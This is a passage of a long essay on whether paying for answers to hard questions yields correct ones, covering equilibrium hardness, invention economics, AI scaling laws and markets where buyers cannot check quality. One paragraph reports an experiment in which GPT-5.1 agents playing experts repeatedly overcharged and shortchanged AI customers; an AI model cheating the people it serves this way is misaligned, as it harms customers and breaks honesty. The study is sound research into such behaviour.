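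In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou gave strong evidence that no fast general method exists. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* explains that finding an equilibrium is as hard as a problem called End of the Line. That problem is like following one-way roads through a vast network of towns, each with at most one road in and one road out. A traveller starts in a town with a road out but no road in. Her route must end somewhere, but it may pass through 2^*n* towns first, and nobody knows a general way to skip ahead.

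The proof converts any such network into a game whose equilibrium reveals the end of a road. To do this, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou designed small games that do arithmetic. Each player chooses "stop" or "go", and the probability of "go" represents a number. To multiply *X* by *Y*, they add a player whose number is *Z*, and a mediator who earns *X* × *Y* for stopping and *Z* for going. The player whose number is *Z* earns money by doing the opposite of the mediator.

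If *Z* were greater than *X* × *Y*, the mediator would go, so the other player would always stop, and *Z* would be zero. If *Z* were smaller, the mediator would stop, so the other player would always go, and *Z* would be one. Both cases are contradictions, so at equilibrium *Z* equals *X* × *Y*. One can join many such games together to build a calculating machine out of self-interested players. Finding their equilibrium is as hard as the End of the Line search.

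The original proof needed several players. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, showed that two are enough. They also showed that it is just as hard to compute equilibrium prices in an Arrow-Debreu market, the standard model of an economy in which prices balance supply and demand for every good.

If the fastest computers would need longer than the lifetime of the universe to find an equilibrium, traders probably could not reach it by haggling. As the computer scientist Kamal Jain put it, "If your laptop can't find it, neither can the market" (quoted in the blog post *The Tractability of Market Equilibria*, 2009).

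The same reasoning applies to a market for answers. A million competing firms, each with the machine from the table, could together handle only twenty more yes-or-no choices than one firm. Competition might lead one of them to discover a better algorithm, but the optimist would still have to explain why such an algorithm exists.

Jain's remark applies only to calculations from information that somebody could type into the laptop, whereas real markets also bring out information that people have never written down. It is also only a conjecture that finding equilibria is hard. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou admit that it could turn out to be easy even if NP-complete problems are hard, so they are slightly less confident in this conjecture than in the hardness of NP-complete problems.

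*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) gives a separate result that doesn't depend on that conjecture. It considers fixed rules by which players might keep adjusting their strategies, requiring only that players who reach an equilibrium stay there. In some games, every such rule fails to converge to the equilibria from some starting points. Players who jump about at random eventually get close to an equilibrium, but this is again brute-force search and takes exponential time. For games without a special kind of coincidence in the payoffs, Milionis and colleagues found a rule that always works, but it moves players straight toward an equilibrium that somebody has to compute beforehand.

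### Why hard problems can have easy cases

These hardness results rule out, at most, a fast method that works for every game. The games people care about may be much easier. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a computer can find an equilibrium quickly. *Computational Complexity in Games and Auctions* (Daskalakis, 2017) adds that many simple ways of learning from experience lead players to the equilibrium payoffs in these games. Approximate equilibria are also easy to compute when players care only about how many others choose each option, which is roughly true of drivers choosing between roads.

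*The Complexity of Coordination*, a Mercatus Center paper that models ordinary economic behaviour, also offers evidence. It reports that simple agents reached an equilibrium in reasonable time on a network in which a few members have very many connections. The paper concludes that computational complexity does not make Nash equilibria less relevant in practice. That is too broad a conclusion to draw from one kind of network, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a real market will behave like the worst one a mathematician can construct.

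Chen and colleagues showed that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm can reliably find an equilibrium quickly, even after small random changes to a game's payoffs. Accepting an approximate equilibrium doesn't always help either. Roughgarden's lectures, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), describe Aviad Rubinstein's proof that, under a somewhat stronger assumption, finding one is still hard once the permitted error is small enough.

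Scott Aaronson concedes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that it is debatable how often this hardness causes trouble in practice. He argues that anyone who thinks the existence of equilibria matters to debates about free markets should think the difficulty of finding them matters too. That seems fair, but a buyer still has to find out whether her own question is one of the easy cases.

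Satisfiability is a problem that is hard in theory but often easy in practice. The task is to choose values for yes-or-no variables that meet all the conditions on a list, such as "A or not B". It was the first problem proved NP-complete. Yet chip designers routinely use programs called satisfiability solvers on problems with hundreds of thousands of variables, for instance to check whether a circuit could produce a wrong output.

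A modern solver tries a value for one variable and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies which of the tried values caused it and adds a condition that forbids that combination. Suppose the list contains "not A or B" and "not A or not B". If the solver sets A to true, B must be both true and false, so A has to be false. In a problem with 100 variables, that contradiction eliminates 2^99 combinations, or half of them.

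This works well on chips because each part of a chip interacts with only a few others. A contradiction usually involves a handful of guesses, so forbidding that combination rules out an enormous number of larger ones. The same solver can get stuck on much smaller problems. Putting 21 pigeons into 20 holes with no sharing is a problem with only 420 variables, and a child can see that it's impossible, but a standard solver doesn't reason by counting and may search practically forever.

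Protein structure prediction long looked like a hopeless search. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape. If each of 100 links could take three positions, there would be about 5 × 10^47 shapes, and the machine from the table would need more than 10^22 years to try them all. In 1998 computer scientists proved that, even in a very simplified model, finding the best shape is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP.

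In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 nevertheless came close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements for about two-thirds of the proteins in a blind test. It compared each protein with related ones from other species instead of trying all the shapes, and looked for pairs of links that tend to change together. Such links often touch in the folded protein, because a change in one makes a matching change in the other useful. AlphaFold combined these clues with patterns it had learned from the public database of measured structures.

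The 1998 theorem was correct, but it covers arbitrary chains, and biologists wanted to know about the chains found in living things. Evolution has mostly kept proteins that fold reliably. AlphaFold also depended on measurements that biologists had been collecting for about fifty years, so the same method would have failed in 1980 on any computer. People who blamed the size of the search had overlooked the lack of data and technique. AlphaFold's successes are limited to proteins with the patterns it exploits, and its predictions tend to be worse for proteins with few known relatives.

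### Telling "impossible" from "not yet"

A funder can learn a good deal about a supposedly impossible question by asking the following:

1. Does a proof or a physical limit rule out what the buyer actually needs? She may be happy with an approximate answer, a probability, or a service that handles only the usual cases.
2. Would an unlimited computer settle the question from what people already know? If so, the thing to look for is some structure that shortens the search. If not, the provider should say what it would measure and how long that would take.
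3. What happens when someone doubles the effort? If every doubling adds the same small step, the obstacle is probably an exploding search or growing errors. If nothing improves at all, an idea or some data may be missing.
4. Does anything already do the job? Living cells fold proteins quickly, which was always a reason to doubt that the problem was hopeless. There is no such encouragement for a forecast of next year's storms.

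Calling a question impossible to answer is justified only if a proof or a physical limit rules out exactly what the buyer wants. Otherwise, we can say only that no method can answer it yet, though one may never be found.

Nobody seems to have measured how often such verdicts are wrong across a representative set of questions. Collections of famous mistakes can't provide the rate, because people rarely write about the verdicts that were right. The Erdős problems give one rough figure. A verdict of "not soon" on the 63 that Epoch AI's attempts left unsolved would have been wrong about at least 12 of them, or 19%, within about two months. That is a high error rate for so short a time, but mathematics was advancing unusually fast and its answers need no new data, so the figure can't be applied to questions about society.

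Verdicts that rest on a proof should be wrong much less often, and mostly when someone has applied the proof to a question it doesn't cover. A verdict of "not yet" has a different weakness, which is that it can never turn out to be wrong unless it includes a date. A provider that uses such a verdict to seek funding should name what is missing and say when it expects to have it.

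## Whether money brings a missing method into being

When no available method can answer a question, someone can pay for a search for a new one. Version (b) of the claim, that expected profit will make a service feasible, depends on how often such searches succeed. Economists have argued about this for decades and have measured it mostly with patents and new drugs, which are easier to count than answers.

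### The case that invention follows demand

Jacob Schmookler did more than any other economist to establish the demand-pull view. In *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (1962), he compared American railroad patents with railroad investment and share prices over about a century and found that all three moved together. Share prices peaked in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912, and then all three declined as people switched to cars and trucks.

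Even after allowing for the time it took to grant a patent, the waves of invention came no earlier than the waves of investment, which suggests that the inventions weren't causing the investment. Schmookler concluded that inventors, like investors, went where they expected to make money. He also found that scientific discoveries played no obvious part in prompting the important inventions in railroads, farming, paper making and oil refining, although many inventions in the last two depended on earlier advances in chemistry.

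Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, retested Schmookler's finding that an industry that invested twice as much had about twice as many patents for the equipment it used. In Schmookler's data, which covered no more than 23 industries, differences in investment accounted for 85% to 92% of the differences in patents. Scherer's team read thousands of patents that 443 large corporations had obtained in 1976 and 1977, and traced each invention to the industries that would use it. Across 245 manufacturing industries, investment accounted for 54% of the differences in patents. When Scherer redid the calculation in percentage terms, an industry with twice the investment had about 61% more patents.

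Money does steer inventors, but nobody patents a solution they failed to find, so these figures can't be used to count the needs that went unmet. Thirty-one of Scherer's industries had no equipment patents, and he had to leave them out of the calculation behind the 61% because a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

Schmookler's own theory was also more modest than version (b). He held that existing knowledge determines which inventions are conceivable at a given time, and that expected costs and benefits mostly determine which of those inventions people make and how soon. On this theory, the shipowners of 1700 could have gotten better ropes by paying for them, but no amount of money could have gotten them a storm forecast. Elsewhere he wrote of "a chronic tendency of technology to lag behind demand."

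### The conjecture that people will invent everything possible

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is more sweeping and doesn't depend on profit. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposed that if scientific and technological efforts do not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He argued that funding affects which capabilities come first, but that people will eventually reach the neglected ones too, either indirectly or because better instruments and understanding have made the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

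Bostrom mentions two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to develop, however long they try. Or people might be able to develop it but never do, even though research in general continues.

The conjecture seems plausible to me, but it offers little help to somebody waiting for an answer. It has no date, so it can't support version (c). Its condition may also fail for a particular question if nobody works on that question or anything related, since a company has good reason to give up after enough failures. And it covers only what some possible technology could provide, when people often disagree about whether any technology could provide the answer. If no technology could forecast how a society will respond to an invention, the forecast would never arrive even if the conjecture were true.

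Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that full automation is inevitable. In their view, physical constraints and economic incentives have largely fixed the course of technology, so people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they decide.

Barnett and his colleagues' main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and his colleagues also estimate that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around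 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. They add that isolated societies developed similar technologies, such as writing and irrigation.

This is decent evidence that inventions come quickly once their prerequisites exist, which supports version (a), and perhaps (b) where only one small step is missing. But according to the same essay, nobody could invent the telescope before people knew how to grind lenses, and on that view a rich customer who wanted one too early would have had to wait. A list of simultaneous discoveries also includes only things that somebody invented, so it leaves out anything people wanted whose prerequisites never arrived.

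The evidence from isolated societies is mixed as well. The Inca governed an empire of millions without a written script or wheeled vehicles, but they met the need for records with a different technology, knotted cords.

In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Drago rejects total technological determinism and argues that people can influence which technologies come first. If he is right, a profitable service might also fail to appear because people chose to develop something else.

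### Wants that stayed unmet

The history of medicine suggests that demand is not enough to produce inventions. People have always wanted to avoid pain and keep their children alive, and the rich have always paid doctors. Yet doctors could do very little about most diseases before the nineteenth century.

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg made this kind of objection to Schmookler in *Science, Invention and Economic Growth* (1974). He read Schmookler as assuming that, given the state of science, every industry can buy as many inventions as it wants at the same price. Rosenberg replied that inventions are not equally possible in all industries, because the sciences behind them develop at different speeds. People understood levers and gears long before they understood bacteria, so inventors could improve textile machines at a time when no reward would have produced a cure for tuberculosis.

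Five years later he and David Mowery reviewed the studies that others were citing as proof of demand-pull and found them "seriously flawed" (Mowery and Rosenberg 1979, *The influence of market demand upon innovation*). Many used "demand" so broadly that it covered influences with little connection to what customers would pay. AcaWiki's summary of the article adds that some had selected on the dependent variable, meaning they looked at innovations that had succeeded and observed that each one met a need. Many failed projects had also been aimed at real needs, so the observation can't explain why some projects succeeded.

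Mowery and Rosenberg thought that both demand and the state of knowledge were crucial, and objected to studying only one. Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, still found the research inconclusive on which of the two drives innovation. Which one is more important on average doesn't much matter for version (b), because if both are necessary, no amount of demand can make up for missing knowledge.

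In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), Richard Nelson examined why the United States could land people on the Moon but not teach children in poor neighbourhoods to read well. He attributed this partly to politics and partly to know-how. Rocket engineers could draw on well-understood physics and test each component before a flight. Educators had much less established knowledge to use, and when one school did well, it was hard to tell why or to repeat the success elsewhere. But governments spent far less on research into teaching than on rockets, so the comparison can't establish that research money would have failed.

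A reward may also fail because nobody tries to solve the problem. Rosenberg remarked in *The Direction of Technological Change* that even developed countries solve only a small fraction of the problems they could solve, because people must first formulate a problem and actively pursue it.

### How much more invention a bigger market buys

Economists describe how invention responds to market size as an elasticity, the percentage change in inventions that goes with a 1% change in market size. Drugs are well suited to measuring it because regulators record every approval and the number of potential patients changes for reasons unrelated to drug research.

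Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used the ageing of the American population to test whether a larger market leads to more new drugs in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004). As the baby boomers grew older, the market for drugs that middle-aged people take expanded, while the market for young people's drugs shrank. A 1% increase in the potential market for a type of drug led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs of that type.

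Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, used sales data from many countries and found a much smaller elasticity, 0.23. At that rate, doubling the market would produce about 17% more new drugs. They calculated that supporting one new drug takes, on average, about $2.5 billion in additional revenue. The two teams measured markets differently, but the first team's elasticity is about seventeen times as large, so using either figure to predict what a reward will achieve calls for great caution.

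A funder can't use either figure to predict what will happen with a particular disease. Suppose researchers have promising ideas for treating 50 diseases, and companies introduce two new drugs for each of them every decade. For another 50 diseases, nobody has a promising idea and no drugs appear. If all 100 markets double and the elasticity is 0.23, the number of new drugs rises from 100 to about 117 a decade. The elasticity would be accurate even if all 17 extra drugs were for the first 50 diseases and there were still none for the other 50.

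Alzheimer's disease has had one of the largest potential markets in medicine for decades. Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong (2014) counted 244 compounds that companies and universities tested against it between 2002 and 2012. Regulators approved one of them, memantine, which eases some symptoms. The first treatments that clearly slow the disease came in the 2020s, and their effect is modest. Money paid for the research behind them, which gives some support to version (b), but people who needed a treatment that slowed the disease in 2005 didn't get one.

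Even where spending reliably produces progress, the research needed for each further gain tends to grow. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) divided the rate of improvement in various fields by the number of researchers working in each. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, progress per researcher had halved about every 13 years since the 1930s. Chips are a good example of version (b), since customers' money paid for one new manufacturing method after another for half a century. But this required an enormous expansion of research, which the industry could afford only because its market was growing so fast.

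### Problems posted for cash

InnoCentive, a website founded in 2001, let companies offer cash for solutions to scientific problems that their own laboratories had failed to solve. Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues (2007), in *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving*, studied 166 problems from 26 firms. The site showed the problems to more than 80,000 scientists, who solved 49, or about 30%.

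That is an impressive result for problems that well-equipped laboratories had already failed to solve. But the success rate doesn't apply to hard questions in general, because the companies chose problems that seemed worth posting and could describe what a solution had to do.

Nearly three-quarters of the winners said they had based their solutions wholly or partly on ones they had already developed, so we can't assume that the money brought 49 new methods into being. Outsiders to a field also did particularly well. In many cases, then, the method already existed but the company didn't know about it, and a cash offer is a good way to find such a method. The other 117 problems remained unsolved, and we can't tell whether they needed a larger reward, a wider audience or an idea that nobody had.

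### Who bears the risk of failure

A funder can pay for a result or for the work of looking for one. The choice determines who loses money if nobody succeeds.

| Form of funding | What the funder pays for | Who bears the cost if research fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | A solution that meets the stated conditions | The people competing for it |
| Advance purchase commitment | Units of a finished product, at an agreed price | The companies developing it |
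| Research grant | The work, whatever it finds | The funder |

A prize funder pays nothing for failed attempts, so competitors have to allow for their own chance of failing. Someone with a 5% chance of winning £20,000 shouldn't spend more than £1,000 on the attempt, unless she expects to gain in some other way. So when the chance of success is low, the prize has to be many times larger than the cost of the research. Competitors also need enough money to live on in the meantime.

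In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to determine longitude at sea. A navigator can find longitude by comparing local time, which he gets from the Sun, with the time at a reference port. Each hour of difference is 15 degrees. The full prize required an error of no more than half a degree, or two minutes of time. On a six-week voyage, that meant a clock could gain or lose only about three seconds a day, and no clock of 1714 was that accurate on a moving ship.

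John Harrison, a self-taught clockmaker, spent over thirty years building a clock accurate enough to find longitude at sea. His fourth timekeeper was only about five seconds out after a voyage to Jamaica in 1761 and 1762. He couldn't have worked for so long on the hope of a prize alone. The board in charge of the prize began advancing him money in 1737, so in practice it also funded his research and shared the risk.

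In 1598, Spain offered a large reward for a way to find longitude at sea, but nobody earned it. Britain's later prize, which people often cite as proof that prizes work, certainly encouraged Harrison. By then, however, clockmakers had developed the pendulum clock and the balance spring, and astronomers had mapped the stars far more accurately. Governments funded some of this work to solve the longitude problem, and England founded the Royal Observatory at Greenwich in 1675 for that purpose. So money helped to create the method, but it took more than 160 years and several kinds of funding.

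The best-known advance purchase commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, which causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of suitable vaccines for poor countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder report in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that companies developed three such vaccines and that over 150 million children received them. Poor countries caught up with the rest of the world in using these vaccines almost five years sooner than they did with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment.

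The commitment was probably worth it, but it barely tested version (b). A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in rich countries since 2000, and companies already had improved versions in late stages of development. They mainly needed a reason to make enough doses for customers who couldn't pay much. The donors had considered a malaria vaccine, which was much further from completion, and chose the easier target. A company would be taking a much larger gamble if it relied on the same promise to work on a question that nobody knows how to answer, so grants are usually the more realistic way to start.

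### Spending and ability in AI

AI developers hope to avoid paying for missing methods one at a time. The Gradient's 2023 essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* recounts that Sam Altman once told investors OpenAI would build general AI first and then let the AI work out how the company could turn a profit. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis similarly planned to solve intelligence and then use it "to solve everything else".

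This is version (b) in its most ambitious form, and there is a better argument for it than there was for most earlier technologies. Developers discovered scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model will improve as they train it with more computing power. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated this one:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

*L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token of text. *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens it learns from. The computing power required is proportional to *N* × *D*. The constant 1.69 represents the unpredictability of the text itself, so spending more money cannot bring the loss below it.

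DeepMind trained its Chinchilla model, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table applies the formula to Chinchilla and to two larger models, each with ten times the parameters and training tokens of the one before. The last column is the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to choose between.

| Computing power | Predicted loss | Loss above the minimum | Equally likely next tokens |
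|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Chinchilla | 1.937 | 0.247 | 6.9 |
| 100 times as much | 1.814 | 0.124 | 6.1 |
| 10,000 times as much | 1.752 | 0.062 | 5.8 |
| Unlimited | 1.690 | 0 | 5.4 |

Each hundredfold increase in computing power halves the avoidable loss, which is the part that training can remove. A 2024 reanalysis, whose authors included all three writers of the Mechanize essay, found somewhat different constants, which make the avoidable loss fall by slightly more than half.

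OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with no more than one ten-thousandth of the computing power. Few investors in research have ever had forecasts like this. A drug company, for example, can't calculate how well a drug will work by testing a thousandth of it. Such forecasts let AI companies justify very large investments before they knew what customers would do with the product. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, remarks in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) that the scaling laws delivered on their promise. His position gives him an interest in the matter, but I think he is right.

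Spending also produced better methods. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that, because of better algorithms, the computing power needed for a given quality of text prediction had halved about every eight months since 2012. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of getting a given score on a test was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test. The average decline is fast, but it doesn't show how quickly the price is falling for a particular task, or whether AI can do that task at all.

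A scaling law predicts a model's loss, which is only loosely connected to any particular ability. OpenAI could also predict how GPT-4 would do on many programming problems, but it admitted that some abilities remained hard to predict. The loss measures how well a model predicts text like the text it was trained on, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the model can answer a question nobody has answered in writing.

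The returns also diminish. In the table, each equal improvement costs a hundred times as much as the one before. Text may also run short. The Gradient repeated a warning that high-quality text might run out by 2026. The team that gave the warning later estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of public human text and moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. The 10,000-times model in the table would need 140 trillion tokens, nearly half of that supply.

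Developers have partly got around the shortage by training models on problems with checkable answers and rewarding correct ones. This has produced large gains, especially in mathematics and programming, but it is also expensive. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts that matching the improvement a model gets from using 100 times as much computing power to answer takes about 10,000 times as much computing power in this kind of training.

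None of this has stopped progress so far, and sceptics have often been too quick to declare a limit. The Gradient quoted an estimate that another tenfold increase in computing power would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and was "not practical", but companies have since gone ahead with spending on that scale. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) accepts the scaling laws but argues that scaling alone can't produce general intelligence, because existing tests leave out much of what it requires. That argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, so I wouldn't put much weight on it until somebody has tested its five predictions.

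### Research done by AI

AI could weaken the most general objection to version (b), that nobody can order a new idea. If software can do research, a funder can get more research by buying more computing power. The steady fall in progress per researcher would then matter less, because software researchers would be cheap to copy.

AI systems have already found better methods for some tasks. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program, another program scores the results, and the system builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous method, based on a 1969 discovery, required. It also sped up part of the training of Google's Gemini models, cutting their total training time by 1%. The saving was small, but it came from AI improving the way people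 make AI.

The recent run of solutions to Erdős problems is stronger evidence. But nobody outside OpenAI knows what the company's proofs cost, so we can't use them to estimate the price of a new method.

AlphaEvolve works on problems where a program can score each attempt, and a computer can check a proof written in Lean. Research on such problems can run through thousands of failures without waiting for anyone. Most research has slower steps. The Gradient describes a project that alternates between summarising papers and moving fluids into test tubes. Automating the summaries leaves the laboratory work as slow as before. If AI did 90% of the work on a project instantly and the other 10% took as long as ever, the project would go only ten times faster.

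### How much of version (b) survives

Version (b) is true as a tendency. Bigger markets attract more inventors, who often succeed, particularly when they need only a modest improvement on something that already works. But there is very little support for the claim that money guarantees a method for a particular question, because all the measurements are averages, which could be the same even if money had achieved nothing on many questions.

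For some questions, AI makes it considerably more likely that spending will produce a missing method. Where the necessary information already exists and a computer can score the attempts, I now expect heavy spending to succeed more often than not, and I would hesitate to bet against it even over a few years. Scaling laws give much less reason for confidence when the data don't exist yet or nobody can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

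AI also makes it less important whether anyone would pay for a particular answer. Companies build general models because they expect to profit from thousands of uses, and the models may then answer questions whose answers would never have earned enough to fund the research. This happened with the Erdős proofs, which had hardly any customers. Bostrom similarly argues that general advances can make a neglected technology easy to develop. This helps people with unprofitable questions, but they depend on the direction general progress happens to take.

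The argument from incentives is weakest on timing. The Gradient cites a review of 31 predictions that people in the industry had made about self-driving cars since 1960. All 27 that had come due by the time of the review were wrong. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, so the people who expected money to solve the problem were eventually right.

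## Whether buyers can tell a right answer from a wrong one

A wrong answer often looks just like a right one, whereas passengers will notice if a driverless taxi can't drive, because it will soon stop or crash. A customer who finds a report convincing will pay for it and perhaps recommend it, whether or not it is correct, so customers reward correct reports only if they can tell them from incorrect ones.

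### How soon buyers can check

Some answers are easy to check. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, and a programmer can run code to see whether it passes her tests. But the tests cover only the cases she included, and although Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, somebody still has to confirm that the statement matches what the customer meant.

Buchsbaum and colleagues prove that a seller can cheat any finite test if the seller knows it in advance and the product has to handle an unlimited number of cases. The seller could build a product that stores the right responses to the test cases and responds wrongly to everything else. Volkswagen's diesel engines passed their emissions tests in much this way.

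One proposal is to keep the test secret. Cryptographic methods let a buyer score an AI model on her own test cases without either showing them to the seller or seeing the model herself. Each score still reveals a little about the test, so the proposal also adds some randomness to the results. The buyer can then use *n* test cases to judge roughly *n*² models before she has to replace the cases. But she can write a test case only if she can recognise the right response to it.

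Buyers can check a forecast only after the event, and a short record of success proves little. About 5.5% of people who guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions will get at least eight right. A longer record would separate skill from luck, but forecasts about new technologies take too long to resolve for most forecasters to build one.

Buyers often never find out whether the advice they paid for was right. A patient who is happy after laser eye surgery doesn't learn how he would have fared with glasses. A ministry that heeds an early warning and retrains workers can't observe the unemployment it may have prevented.

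### How careless providers drive out careful ones

Suppose two providers sell answers to the same kind of question. A right answer is worth $200 to a buyer and a wrong one is worth nothing.

| | Careful provider | Careless provider |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of producing an answer | $100 | $10 |
| Chance that the answer is right | 80% | 30% |
| Average worth of an answer to the buyer | $160 | $60 |

If buyers could see the difference, they would choose the careful provider. It could charge $105 and leave each buyer $55 better off on average, whereas the careless provider could offer a gain of at most $50 without losing money.

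Suppose buyers know these figures but can't tell which provider is which. A higher price doesn't identify the careful provider, because the careless one can charge it too. If each provider has half the customers, an answer is worth $110 on average, so buyers will pay at most that. At that price, the careful provider makes a profit of $10 per answer and the careless one makes $100.

The careless provider can spend some of that money on advertising. Once it has 70% of the customers, the average answer is worth only $90, which doesn't cover the careful provider's costs, so the careful provider closes. Buyers will then pay up to $60 for answers that are wrong 70% of the time, and the remaining provider can still make $50 on each one. Anyone who looked only at sales and profits would conclude that the market had supplied the service.

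Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, described this process using second-hand cars. Owners know whether their cars are any good and buyers don't, so buyers offer an average price. Owners of good cars find it too low and keep them, which lowers the average quality and then the price. Lecture notes from MIT pair this result with the full disclosure principle, roughly its inverse. If sellers can easily prove quality, those with the best goods will do so, and buyers will assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. This principle applies to a provider with a proof in Lean, while a provider of careful career advice usually faces the problem Akerlof described.

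Unlike the buyer of a bad car, who finds out when it breaks down, the buyer of a credence good may never learn that it was bad. In that case, even repeated purchases don't teach her which sellers to avoid. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) uses a standard model of such markets. Each customer has either a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and only the expert can tell which. A thorough treatment costs the expert 6 and solves both kinds, while a quick one costs 2 and solves only the small kind. A solution is worth 10 to the customer.

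An expert under no restrictions will give every customer the quick treatment and charge for the thorough one. Customers expect this, and competition pushes the price down to 3. Half the customers leave with their problems unsolved. Four experts and four customers together gain 12 on average. If the law makes experts solve every problem, the price rises to 5 and the total gain doubles to 24, though experts still overcharge people with small problems.

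Erlei and Meub then had copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play both roles. When the agents met only once, most markets broke down, except under the liability rule or when Erlei and Meub told the experts to value everyone's total gain. Over 16 rounds, most of the AI customers started buying because prices fell, but experts not told to care about others kept cheating them. The customers focused on low prices and overlooked the incentives that profit margins gave the experts. So giving buyers AI assistants doesn't automatically solve the problem, at least with that model.

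Liability worked because the simulation enforced the rule perfectly. Erlei and Meub note that in real markets an expert's fraud or negligence often can't be proved. Experts could also commit publicly to how they will behave. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), Erlei found that human experts who cared about their customers could outcompete selfish ones by handing their decisions to an AI system with a published objective. Customers who couldn't see the objective trusted AI experts less than human ones.

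### What a higher price bought at Google Answers

Google Answers, which ran from 2002 to 2006, let people post questions with a price of $2 to $200. Only researchers Google had selected could give official answers, and they kept 75% of the price. In *Knowledge Market Design*, Chen, Ho and Kim (2010) used the site for a field experiment to test whether paying more gets a better answer.

Chen, Ho and Kim describe the design in a 2008 working paper. In 2005 they posted 100 real questions from the Internet Public Library, a free reference service. They made four different offers, each for 25 questions: $20, $30, $20 plus a promised $10 tip, and $20 plus a $10 tip if the answer was satisfactory. The site's researchers answered 76 questions, and Chen and colleagues analysed 75. Eight graduate students with training in library reference work rated each answer without seeing the price or who had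 written it. The students also rated 125 answers from the site's archive.

Across all 200 answers, each extra dollar in price came with about 13 more words but no detectable improvement in quality. Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers who don't know how to improve an answer may lengthen it to justify the price, since customers can see the effort. Trained raters also gave the archived answers lower marks, on average, than customers had.

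The finding that higher prices bring longer answers is weaker than it sounds. In the 75 experimental answers, an extra dollar went with about seven more words, but the margin of error was so wide that the true effect could easily be zero. The clear result comes from the archive, where askers chose their own prices. People with complicated questions probably offered more, and such questions need longer answers whatever the price.

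The experiment also used fairly easy questions, such as why the area around London is called the home counties. Chen and colleagues discarded any question that their assistants couldn't answer within half an hour. So the results can show whether money makes people better at applying a method that already works, but not what a large payment would do where no method exists.

In *Predictors of Answer Quality in Online Q&A Sites*, Harper, Raban and colleagues (2008) reached the opposite conclusion about quality. They posted questions to several sites and found that paying more led to better answers. According to a news report, *Study finds you get what you pay for with online Q&A sites* (2008), they asked 126 questions and got the best answers for $10 or more, while $3 answers were no better than those on Yahoo! Answers, a free site. Chen and colleagues point out that Harper's raters were English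 students, who may have mistaken length for quality. The raters also judged each paid answer together with the unpaid comments below it.

*Why Pay?* (Hsieh, Kraut and Hudson, 2010) offers another way to reconcile the results. It examined 400 paid questions on Mahalo Answers, where several people could answer the same question. Questions with rewards above $3 got 25% more answers than $1 questions, and 33% more from people with high ratings, and the answers were longer. But askers were not significantly more likely to rate the best answer as good. A higher reward may therefore improve the whole set of answers without improving the best one. Askers' ratings are a weak measure of quality, as Hsieh and colleagues admit, because the askers hadn't known the answer themselves.

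Some services reward popularity more directly. On Fenda, a Chinese app that started in 2016, people paid experts and celebrities to record one-minute answers. Other users could listen for about 14 cents, which the asker and the answerer shared. Jan, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Payment Based Question and Answering Service*, studied 212,082 answers and found that experts replied within eight hours on average. They also found that a few users aggressively used simple rules for making money from the system. The highest earner, a billionaire's son, charged $500 for answers about gossip and investment, and over 9,000 people paid to hear each one. Listeners paid before they heard the answer, so an interesting question from a famous person could earn a lot even if the answer was worthless.

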